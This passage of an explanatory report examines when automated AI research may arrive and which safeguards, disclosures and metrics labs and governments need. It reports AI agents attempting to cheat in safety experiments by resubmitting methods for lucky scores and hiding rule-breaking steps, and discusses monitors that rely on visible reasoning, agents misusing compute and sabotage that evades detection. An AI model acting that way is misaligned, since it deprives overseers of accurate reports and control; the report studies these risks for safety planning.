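To compare Claude with people, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Anthropic says Claude closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct.

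Agents still have the advantage of repeating work cheaply. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

In the test most relevant to the safety argument, a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. If this continued to work, each generation could help align the next. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

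All of these failures already had good tests. An early version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" ones. The hardest alignment problems have no such tests. Researchers don't know, for example, how to test whether they have found out everything a model knows, or how to supervise a system that understands its work better than they do. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because their mistakes may go unnoticed. The agents attempted to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score or by hiding a step that broke the rules. The monitor caught these attempts partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning,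 and future models may not.

Even if AI systems can do good safety research, that doesn't justify building them sooner, because the same systems also speed up work on capabilities. A lab that spends 10% of its research effort on safety and automates everything equally well might do ten times as much of both, but no more safety research for each step in capability than before. It could improve that ratio by moving researchers and computing power to safety, which doesn't require an earlier date. OpenAI itself warns that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace. The experiment also used existing models, so labs can already get this benefit.

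An earlier expected date for automated AI research makes automated safety research more urgent, because people working without AI are less likely to finish in time. It does not change the case for acceleration, because bringing automated researchers forward by a month also brings forward the dangers they are supposed to help with.

### The lives that delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who believes this has to take into account the people who would die during a delay.

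The philosopher Nick Bostrom has turned the point into a model. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, the launch increases life expectancy when

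(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The model is more useful when it includes safety research that reduces the risk over time, because waiting then has a benefit as well as a drawback. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in the version where all future years count equally.

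| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the reduction in catastrophe risk outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year. If the initial risk is 20% and progress cuts it by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths reduce the average chance of survival by about two points. The gain and loss are about equal, so the best delay is short.

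The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets a life expectancy of 40 years by giving everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, although most people's risk is low now and rises with age. He also notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year. A rough recalculation with death rates near that level lengthens the delay in this example from eight months to about ten years.

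A later version of the model separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes much faster once researchers can study the real system, so the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it widely. At an initial risk of 80%, the best plan is not to hurry, and to pause for 2.2 years after AGI arrives.

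Bostrom calls the strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a lab develops AI quickly and then pauses before full deployment. A lab that moves quickly on this plan needs to be sure that it can pause later. If a rival is three months behind, a pause of 1.3 years is possible only if the rival pauses too. Bostrom also warns that work might move to less cooperative states or into the military during a pause, and that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

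The most important objection, which Haggstrom makes in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Haggstrom also thinks that few people would accept a substantial risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a very long life, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that his model leaves out future generations and does not by itself imply any policy. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays can be best for humanity's future if they lower the risk of extinction.

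A near date weakens this argument for acceleration, because there is less waiting to cut. With AGI 20 years away and an initial risk of 20%, the best launch time in Bostrom's model is 18.7 years ahead of schedule. If AGI already exists, the best choice at the same initial risk is to pause for 1.3 years. Someone who accepts all his assumptions and expects AGI very soon should therefore spend more effort on making that pause possible than on arriving earlier.

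### Getting there before an authoritarian state

Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because democracies would then leave the technology to authoritarian powers. This argument assumes that at least one authoritarian government will pursue powerful AI whatever others do, that it would be dangerous for that government to have it first, and that a slowdown in democracies would let that government overtake them. It also assumes that whoever builds the system can control it, because otherwise it matters much less which country builds it first.

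Whether a slowdown would let China overtake the United States depends on how long it lasts. Most estimates put Chinese developers six to nine months behind, so if they kept the same pace, a three-month American pause would leave a lead of three to six months. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. Chinese developers who learn partly from American models would also have less to copy during a pause. According to thezvi, Amodei agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

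With a lead this size, the argument is a reason to limit how long a country slows down alone, but not a reason to go faster than today. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the estimated lead. The United States could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or if tighter controls on chip exports widened the gap.

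Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, fear of authoritarian rivals is his main objection, and a verifiable agreement would remove it. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Thezvi finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

A near date makes this argument more urgent, but it also gives rivals less time to catch up. If automated research arrives in 2028, American labs could probably pause for a few months without losing their lead, but not for two years. If it arrives in 2045, a few months gained now will hardly affect who develops it first. The supply of chips, energy and skilled researchers over the next two decades will matter far more.

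## What has to be ready before automated research arrives?

A lab that starts a two-year security programme in December 2026 will finish it nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If the researcher arrives in 2045 instead, the lab could start in 2040 and still finish before then. The expected date therefore affects which safeguards a lab has to start work on immediately and which it can leave until it knows more or has better AI systems to help.

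### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose four safeguards that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government:

1. The lab's staff thoroughly understand how it trains its systems, tests them and establishes that they are safe, even when AI agents do the work.
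2. The lab can detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. The lab quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
4. The lab's security can stop well-resourced hackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing its critical software.

A lab needs the first two safeguards by the time agents do most of its research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues consider that point reached when giving up the agents would reduce the lab's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. OpenAI may already be close, since its median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the agents. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but this one suggests that OpenAI needs both safeguards now.

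A lab needs the other two a little later, before agents can rapidly improve AI systems to the point where those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Rapidly" means within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of the leading training runs and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that this may never happen. If it does, theft becomes much more dangerous, because a stolen system could keep improving itself without the thief needing a skilled research staff.

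The first safeguard gets harder to maintain as research speeds up. Clymer and colleagues want people to inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and they oppose letting AI systems judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. But AI systems now write so much code that people can't read all of it closely, so a lab has to decide which details matter most for safety and keep enough experts who understand them. Clymer and colleagues don't specify how much understanding is enough.

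### Which measures take longest

Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, but they don't give separate estimates for each practice. Labs can do some things much faster. OpenAI restricted its Astra work to more secure research environments within a week, presumably because it had already built them.

The table lists measures roughly in order of how long they take. The figure for power lines comes from a US Department of Energy review cited in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The other times are rough estimates.

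| Measure | Who must act | Time needed | Does AI help shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power lines for data centres | Governments, utilities | About ten years | Very little |
| Security against the most capable state hackers | Labs, intelligence agencies | Several years | Partly: it speeds up software work but not construction or staff vetting |
| Stockpiles and factories for vaccines and medicines | Health agencies, manufacturers | Years | It speeds up design more than production |
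| Legal powers to intervene in a lab | Legislatures | Years | It speeds up drafting but not votes or court cases |
| Technology to verify international limits | Governments, chipmakers, labs | Years | It speeds up prototypes, but rivals still have to test and trust them |
| Trained government specialists | Governments | One to several years | Partly |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Labs | Months for a basic system | Yes, if the monitoring models are trustworthy |
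| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Labs, outside evaluators | Months, then regular replacement | It helps more with running tests than with designing them |
| Incident plans and shutdown drills | Labs, governments | Weeks to months | Very little |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Software maintainers, labs | Continuous | Greatly |

Money can't fully make up for a late start on security. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at enterprise scale. RAND thinks builders could use existing hardware and would need no fundamental breakthroughs. But this facility would only run finished models. A lab that automates its research also has to protect the much larger clusters where it trains and tests new models, which many of its staff and agents need to access. No commercial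 AI data centre today is close to the highest of RAND's security levels.

Verification, which would let rivals check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, is even less developed. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on it worldwide. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would supply test hardware, offer prizes and build a fully verifiable data centre. One proposed contest would give teams real computing clusters and mock agreements, then reward them for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Verification can also conflict with security, since measuring devices give attackers more ways into a building. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend separate facilities for verification and security, which adds to the work governments have to start early.

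Monitoring is quicker to set up, but basic monitoring may not be enough, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A monitor that can withstand deliberate sabotage by a capable agent will take longer to build, so Clymer and colleagues recommend strengthening controls gradually as automation increases. People also need to keep working on tests for dangerous capabilities, because AI models are still bad at designing such tests.

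An incident plan takes little work to write. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare plans for severe job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. These plans still depend on slower measures, because an official may need a new law before they can order a shutdown.

Maintainers should fix the most critical software now, because attackers' tools are improving too, but can leave minor code until better AI makes repairs cheaper. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling about every five months, and that Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. They suggest using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaws, before 2030.

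### Which work is better done early

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) offers a more general way to decide what to do first. Ord gives one reason to delay work on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and four reasons to start early.

The reason to wait is that distant dangers are hard to see clearly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord thinks specific research done too early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

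Some kinds of work gain value from an early start:

- Changing course. If a field is working on the wrong problem, an early correction saves more wasted effort.
- Self-improvement. A degree or a better-run organisation pays off for longer if it comes sooner.
- Growth. Early fundraising and recruitment can bring in people and money that bring in more of both.
- Serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next.

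Ord is least sure about serial depth. It's unclear how many years in advance research whose steps must be done in order has to begin, and the business examples he knows suggest a couple of years at most.

He concludes that people should build general resources and look for the right direction early, then do most of the direct work on a particular danger later. Money, political influence and skilled people remain useful even if the danger differs from the one they expected. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the field respectable enough to attract other scientists.

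This advice depends heavily on the expected arrival date. Ord assumed that most AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on expert medians of 2040 and 2050. Suppose a training programme increases the number of safety researchers by 20% a year. Their number would grow by about a quarter over the 15 months to March 2028, and 27-fold over 18 years. A lab that expects automated research in 2028 should therefore put most of its safety staff on direct work with the models it has, while a lab that expects it in 2045 has good reason to spend much more on training and basic research.

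Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to prioritise preparing for early dates. If AI comes soon, only people working now can reduce the danger, whereas future researchers can still work on the scenarios in which it comes late. He concluded that people might be underinvesting in preparation for early arrival, even though it was relatively unlikely. That may have changed, since Ord suspects in *Broad Timelines* that some AI safety professionals now go beyond insuring against an early date and are betting on one.

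### Postponing engineering-heavy research

AI coding agents give safety researchers a newer reason to wait. Some argue that a project that is mostly programming should start now only if someone needs the result soon, because agents will soon do that work in a fraction of the time.

Suppose an experiment needs 12 months of programming today and AI halves the time required each year. A team that starts two years from now needs three months. It saves nine months of work, but its result arrives 15 months later than if it had started immediately. Waiting makes sense if nobody needs the result before 2030, but if a lab needs the result in March 2028 to decide how to supervise an automated researcher, it arrives a year too late.

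While it waits, the team can write down its hypothesis, design the experiment and decide which results would change the lab's plans. AI systems have improved less at choosing ideas than at writing code, so the team's time is probably better spent on this planning than on programming. Once AI can do the programming with little human effort, the team could give agents several finished designs at once.

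The saving is smaller when a project involves more than programming. If programming takes only half of the 12 months and the rest goes to training runs and interpreting results, waiting two years cuts the total to seven and a half months instead of three. A result also needs time to influence people. A finding published a month before automated research arrives will hardly change how other labs build their systems, especially if its authors work outside the leading labs.

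Researchers also learn by doing experiments themselves. If a generation of researchers leaves the engineering to agents, fewer people will be able to check the agents' work, which would undermine the first of the four minimum safeguards. Some experiments, such as tests of whether today's agents can evade monitoring, are urgent because they concern systems already in use.

Perhaps the most serious problem with relying on AI systems for safety research is that nobody knows when to stop waiting. The plan assumes a final burst of safety work just before AI systems become too powerful to control, and a lab could easily miss that moment. Even if it judged the timing correctly, its safety team would need large amounts of computing power just when every other team wanted it. A lab with such a plan should therefore reserve that computing power in advance and decide who can release it.

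### What people can't leave to later AI systems

It is also tempting to wait before reforming laws and institutions, since a superintelligent adviser might design better ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that would mean for governments, they imagine past events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

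People and institutions would not speed up to match faster technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last century's technological change while awake for an hour and 40 minutes a day. If technology moves ten times faster, the equivalent of 20 years of change happens in the two years it might take to pass a law.

They give two reasons not to leave everything to future AI. Some dangers will come before anyone has a superintelligent system they can trust. Some solutions, such as a promise to share power, only work if people agree on them beforehand. Rival companies or countries might accept such a promise while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has much less reason to make it afterwards.

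MacAskill and Moorhouse want democracies to spread data centres and chip production among themselves and to keep frontier AI available to many parties. They also want more responsible people in charge of AI development, and fewer bureaucratic obstacles to governments' use of AI. Developers could start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice now, so that officials have tested them before a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space.

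These preparations need to start at different times. A lab can build and test a forecasting tool in months, but redistributing chip factories takes many years. Rules for resources in space can probably wait longer, although a technological explosion might suddenly make them urgent. Broad access to frontier AI could conflict with keeping dangerous systems secure. Labs can reduce this conflict by letting many people use a model while keeping its weights, the learned numbers that would let someone copy it, on protected servers.

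Chan and colleagues explain why AI will help with some defences much more than others. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attacks and repairs. In biology, it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Governments therefore can't count on a future AI to replace missing factories and medical staff in time.

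Chan and colleagues also want protection against governments that misuse AI. They suggest AI tools that strengthen checks between branches of government, rules that require official AI systems to obey the law, and civil society access to systems that can detect and document abuses. These safeguards take time to establish, and officials who already hold unchecked power have little reason to introduce them.

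### Measures that are useful at any date

If the date is so uncertain, it makes sense to start with measures that help whenever automated research arrives. Fist and colleagues make 23 "low-regret" recommendations for the United States. Each measure had to target only serious and irreversible harms and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It had to bring clear benefits or impose little burden even if automated research and its risks proved unlikely. It also could not systematically disadvantage cautious labs and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

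Besides verification and secure data centres, the recommendations include:

- A budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, whose staff would work inside the leading AI companies.
- A pathogen early-warning system, at $80 million a year, and stockpiles of respirators and medical supplies.
- Guidelines, drawn up in advance, for moving staff and computing power from automated research to safety work and commercial uses if the risks become too high.
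- Tighter controls on exports of AI chips and the equipment that makes them.
- Faster approval of power lines and data centres.
- Talks with China about risk management and verification.

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had questioned this approach in March 2025 in *What if the timelines are correct?* He listed measures he had long supported because they would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived: outside testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he was increasingly worried that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought these measures would almost certainly be too weak if it did.

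Clark then described three stronger measures that people might regret if AI came later. Labs could adopt security so strict that it made their employees' working lives miserable. Governments could require outside testing before a company releases a model. And people worried about AI could publicise or demonstrate specific misuses to convince policymakers, at the risk of giving attackers ideas.

His second measure needs adjusting for automated research. A lab can use a model to build its successor months before releasing either, so a test before public release may come too late. Chan and colleagues suggest independent evaluations before a lab uses a model internally. This fixes the timing but delays the lab when speed is most valuable to it.

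A short timeline mainly adds quicker and blunter substitutes for measures that would take too long.

| Slow measure | Substitute when time is short | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| High security throughout the company | Isolate the most capable systems from outside networks | Slower research and frustrated staff |
| Technology that verifies limits without revealing secrets | Large-scale inspections and monitoring by intelligence agencies | Rivals have to accept intrusion or rely on incomplete intelligence |
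| Laws based on well-tested standards | Compulsory tests by outsiders before internal use | Delays, unreliable tests and political backlash |
| Gradual education of officials | Public demonstrations of misuse | Lost credibility and ideas for attackers |

Isolation is probably the best of these substitutes. A lab can impose it on its own, apply it only to its most capable systems, and lift it later. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it reduced internet access for its most capable systems.

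### Is preparation cheap if the date is wrong?

Some measures are worth having even if automated research doesn't arrive until 2045. A pathogen warning system helps against natural epidemics, and more secure software protects hospitals and power plants from human hackers. Funding CAISI at $84 million a year until 2045 would cost about $1.5 billion, a small sum for a national government.

Other preparations go out of date. Labs have to replace tests as models master them, and a monitor built for today's agents may be useless for later ones. RAND is confident in its secure data centre for a five-year operating period. If a lab opened one in 2028 and had to replace it every five years, it would need four by 2045, at a total cost of up to $1.4 billion in today's prices. The lab could avoid most of that cost by waiting, but it would have no protection if automated research arrived early.

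Strict security slows research, which can hurt a lab much more than the expense does. It may therefore make sense for a short emergency but fail as a permanent policy. If it made a lab 10% slower, the lab would lose six weeks of progress in the 15 months before March 2028. A lab with a three-month lead would still be ahead. But if its rivals kept their pace, the lead would be gone after 30 months, and by 2045 the lab would be almost two years behind where it could have been. Managers would probably relax the rules long before then, as Clark fears.

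Two of the measures that Fist and colleagues call low-regret are harder to defend. New power lines take about ten years to build, so a project that starts now won't help a lab that automates its research in 2028. If automation comes later, the extra electricity will let labs run more automated researchers and may make the dangerous period start sooner. Fist and colleagues reply that more computing power would extend the American lead and give the country more time to manage the risks. That extra time would help only if American companies used it to work on safety.

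Export controls, by contrast, limit China's computing power now. Fist and colleagues think that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could in the best case extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. But Ord warns that by 2035 the controls may have backfired by encouraging China to strengthen its own chip industry. His objection applies less to controls on chipmaking equipment, which directly hold back that industry, though China has more time to find substitutes the longer the controls last.

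Ord expects that if a widely reported arrival date passes without dramatic change, many people will dismiss those who mentioned it, even if they had described it as only one possibility. Those who were dismissed might then struggle to get support for precautions when automated research really is close. If a measure is useful at any date, officials can avoid some of this risk by arguing for it on the basis of its ordinary benefits.

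Labs and governments can also reduce regret by starting the slow parts of an expensive measure early and postponing the most expensive parts. RAND's proof-of-concept facility would cost about a seventh as much as the enterprise-scale version. Building it would train staff and reveal design problems, so a lab could expand faster if evidence of an early arrival grew stronger. The lab could also hire security specialists and practice isolating its systems without yet requiring every researcher to work under emergency rules.

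## Would sharing knowledge about progress make the race safer?

A lab or a government can delay its most expensive precautions until there is stronger evidence that automated research is close, but only if that evidence arrives in time. A few competing companies hold most of that evidence. If they shared more of it, outsiders could prepare better, and a lab that was cutting precautions for fear of a rival might stop if it learned that the rival was far behind. But the lab might also learn that the rival was closer than it had thought.

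OpenAI's staff recognized that sharing their figures on research automation could help or do harm. In the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one team member warned that recursive self-improvement could soon contribute more to AI capabilities than anything else, but that by default only a few labs would see it happening. Another asked readers which graphs would have been better left unpublished.

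### Five things a lab can share

The answer depends on what a lab shares.

| What the lab shares | Who gains most | What it may give away | What a near date changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of research automation | Governments, forecasters and other labs | How it uses its computing power, and how far ahead it is | Figures go out of date faster |
| Incidents | Labs with similar agents, and possible victims | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | The same failure may soon happen elsewhere |
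| Safety methods | Other labs and their users | Sometimes a better product | Rivals have less time to adopt the methods |
| Access for outside evaluators | Governments and the public | Trade secrets, if an evaluator leaks them | Evaluators have less time to learn how the lab works |
| Capabilities, such as model weights or training methods | Rivals, customers and defenders | The lead itself | Defenders need access sooner, but so do attackers |

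Even indicators that look harmless can help a competitor. OpenAI disclosed that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and that everyone in the top tenth of users was using more than $7,000 worth. A rival could use those numbers to decide how much computing power to give its own staff. It would still have to work out how to use that computing power, so the loss to OpenAI is probably small.

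Incident reports can change what other companies do. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) attributes Amodei's decision to call for a slower pace to two developments, the Hugging Face break-in and the growing role of AI in building its successors. The break-in was a failure at OpenAI, and it helped change the position of OpenAI's main rival. A lab that reads such a report can also check its own test environments for the same weakness.

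Labs still have a reason to report too little. An incident report mostly benefits others, while the lab that publishes it may lose customers' confidence. A legal duty to report or a reciprocal agreement between labs could correct this. Labs can leave out details that would help an attacker.

In an earlier paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom wrote that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. He worried more that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that takes time or limits performance.

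Publishing a training method matters more if automated research is expected soon. If automated research arrives in 2045, a method published in 2026 will have spread to every serious competitor long before then. If it arrives in 2028, the same publication could use up the few months of lead that a careful lab had meant to spend on safety. Safety methods are better to share when time is short, although they are not always distinct from methods that improve capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers.

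### Systems that outsiders don't know about

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, which it tested and refined for six months before releasing it in 2023, but GPT-4 could do little to help build its successor. As soon as a new model runs, a lab can now use it to help build the next one.

Secrecy matters more as research speeds up. If a lab uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and progress runs at ten times today's pace, the public will judge the state of AI by systems that are behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace.

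Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. Information leaves companies partly through employees who change jobs or talk to outsiders. A lab that needed only a few researchers would have fewer people who could leak its plans or object to them.

The law does little to fill the gap. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators the company must report. They cite laws in California and New York, the European Union's code of practice, and *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* by Kwon and Casper (2026). California's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. But a lab could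 describe its procedures in full without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This partly serves its own interest, since OpenAI plans to publish such data anyway and a law would make its rivals do the same. The proposal would be weak if companies could choose their own indicators, because they could publish only the ones that made them look good. Chan and colleagues want standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, with the strictest duties for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass some threshold of ability.

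### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether labs would keep such systems to themselves. They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from the wider industry or nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

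Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on secrecy, ten expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The study's summary says 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Less demanding wording may explain the higher figure, and ten of 20 is the safer number for outright predictions.

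Researchers who expected secrecy mostly gave commercial reasons. In 12 interviews, they said a company would help its competitors by selling them its best research tool. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power. One researcher thought that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a lab would earn more by using its chips than by renting them out. In six, they raised security, including the risk that a rival would train its own model on the tool's outputs.

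The main argument for release was that labs need money. A startup founder pointed out that a lab has to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. Others expected the government to step in, or thought that secrets would leak anyway. Several expected a compromise in which a lab sells a weaker version and keeps the full model for itself.

Events since then fit the compromise best. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff were using a more capable model than their customers could buy. OpenAI held back one version of Astra and released a better one in November. So far, labs have delayed releasing their research models more often than they have decided not to release them.

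Field and his co-authors also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Opinion was split. A former lab researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule is crude but hard to argue away. Critics raised three problems:

- A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure.
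- Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance without very intrusive surveillance.
- A limit set too early blocks useful work, and one set too late is useless.

Anthropic's threshold illustrates the first problem. Its policy refers to AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Even with this numerical definition, METR and Anthropic have disagreed about whether a speed-up just below twofold should count as twofold.

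Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often before anyone asked them about it, though according to the summary almost all participants favoured transparency. The five wanted companies to report on automation and give outsiders a view of internal deployment. Even with transparency, someone would eventually have to make the hard decision about which reported figure justifies stepping in.

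The study is better evidence about researchers' reasons than about how common each opinion is. Only 14% of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and people who worry about the subject were probably more willing to discuss it. One researcher grouped the answers into themes, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants into the categories used to calculate the percentages.

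### Fourteen ways to measure automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could report. Some track how much research AI systems do, and others track whether safety work and human oversight keep up. The last column gives the paper's rating of how sensitive the information is.

| Metric | How a lab would collect it | How it could mislead | Sensitivity |
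|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Run agents on benchmarks | Tests are tidier than real work, and answers may leak into training data | Low |
| AI compared with people and mixed teams | Give all three the same tasks | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen | Low to moderate |
| Share of sabotage that monitors catch | Instruct a model to sabotage work in a copy of the lab's systems | It doesn't show whether models would do this unprompted | Low to moderate |
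| Misalignment | Run tests for deception, cheating and sabotage | Models may recognise a test and behave better | Low to moderate |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Compare models built with different budgets | Gains may come from larger training runs | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on productivity | Regular surveys | New tools impress people, who then get used to them | Low |
| AI's role in major decisions | A survey each time managers approve a training run or release | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI | High |
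| How researchers spend their time | Software that classifies activity on their screens | It misses thinking done away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-made work | Check samples of code, analyses and logs | Labs may define defects differently and overlook some | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts to subvert research | Monitor agents and record each case | Agents may hide attempts, and honest errors can look like sabotage | Moderate to high |
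| Number and performance of researchers | Staff records | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing power | Classify jobs on the lab's computers | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change it | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Company accounts | Chip prices and large training runs also change it | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | A list of permissions | Daily practice may be looser than the rules | Moderate to high |

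Computing's share of research spending can easily mislead as a measure of how much research AI has automated. Suppose a lab's research budget consists of $1 billion for staff and $4 billion for computing power, so computing's share is 80%. If the lab doubles its computing budget for one large training run, the share rises to 89%, even though AI has taken over no additional work.

Reported incidents can even fall while sabotage attempts rise. If agents make 10 attempts at sabotage and the monitors catch half, the lab reports five. If the next generation makes 20 attempts but hides them better, so the monitors catch only a fifth, the lab reports four. Readers of both reports would think the problem had shrunk. The test in which a model sabotages work on instruction helps here, because if monitors caught a smaller share of that sabotage, the lab would have a warning that its incident count had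 become less reliable.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want companies to combine metrics. A lab should worry, for instance, if AI takes a larger part in major decisions while defects in the AI's work become more common. They also recommend separate figures for safety and capabilities research, since an average speed-up could hide that only capabilities research was getting faster.

OpenAI has tried an indicator that is not on the list. It counted daily posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and found that they were falling. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is useful because staff had no reason to change their behaviour for a survey. But it shows only that agents have become good at fixing infrastructure problems, which is a much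 smaller claim than that they can do research.

The most informative data are also among the most sensitive. A breakdown of research spending, for example, would help governments judge whether computing power is a bottleneck, but it would interest competitors too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures and publish only industry totals. Companies could start with surveys, permission lists and staff numbers, which are easy for them to collect. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

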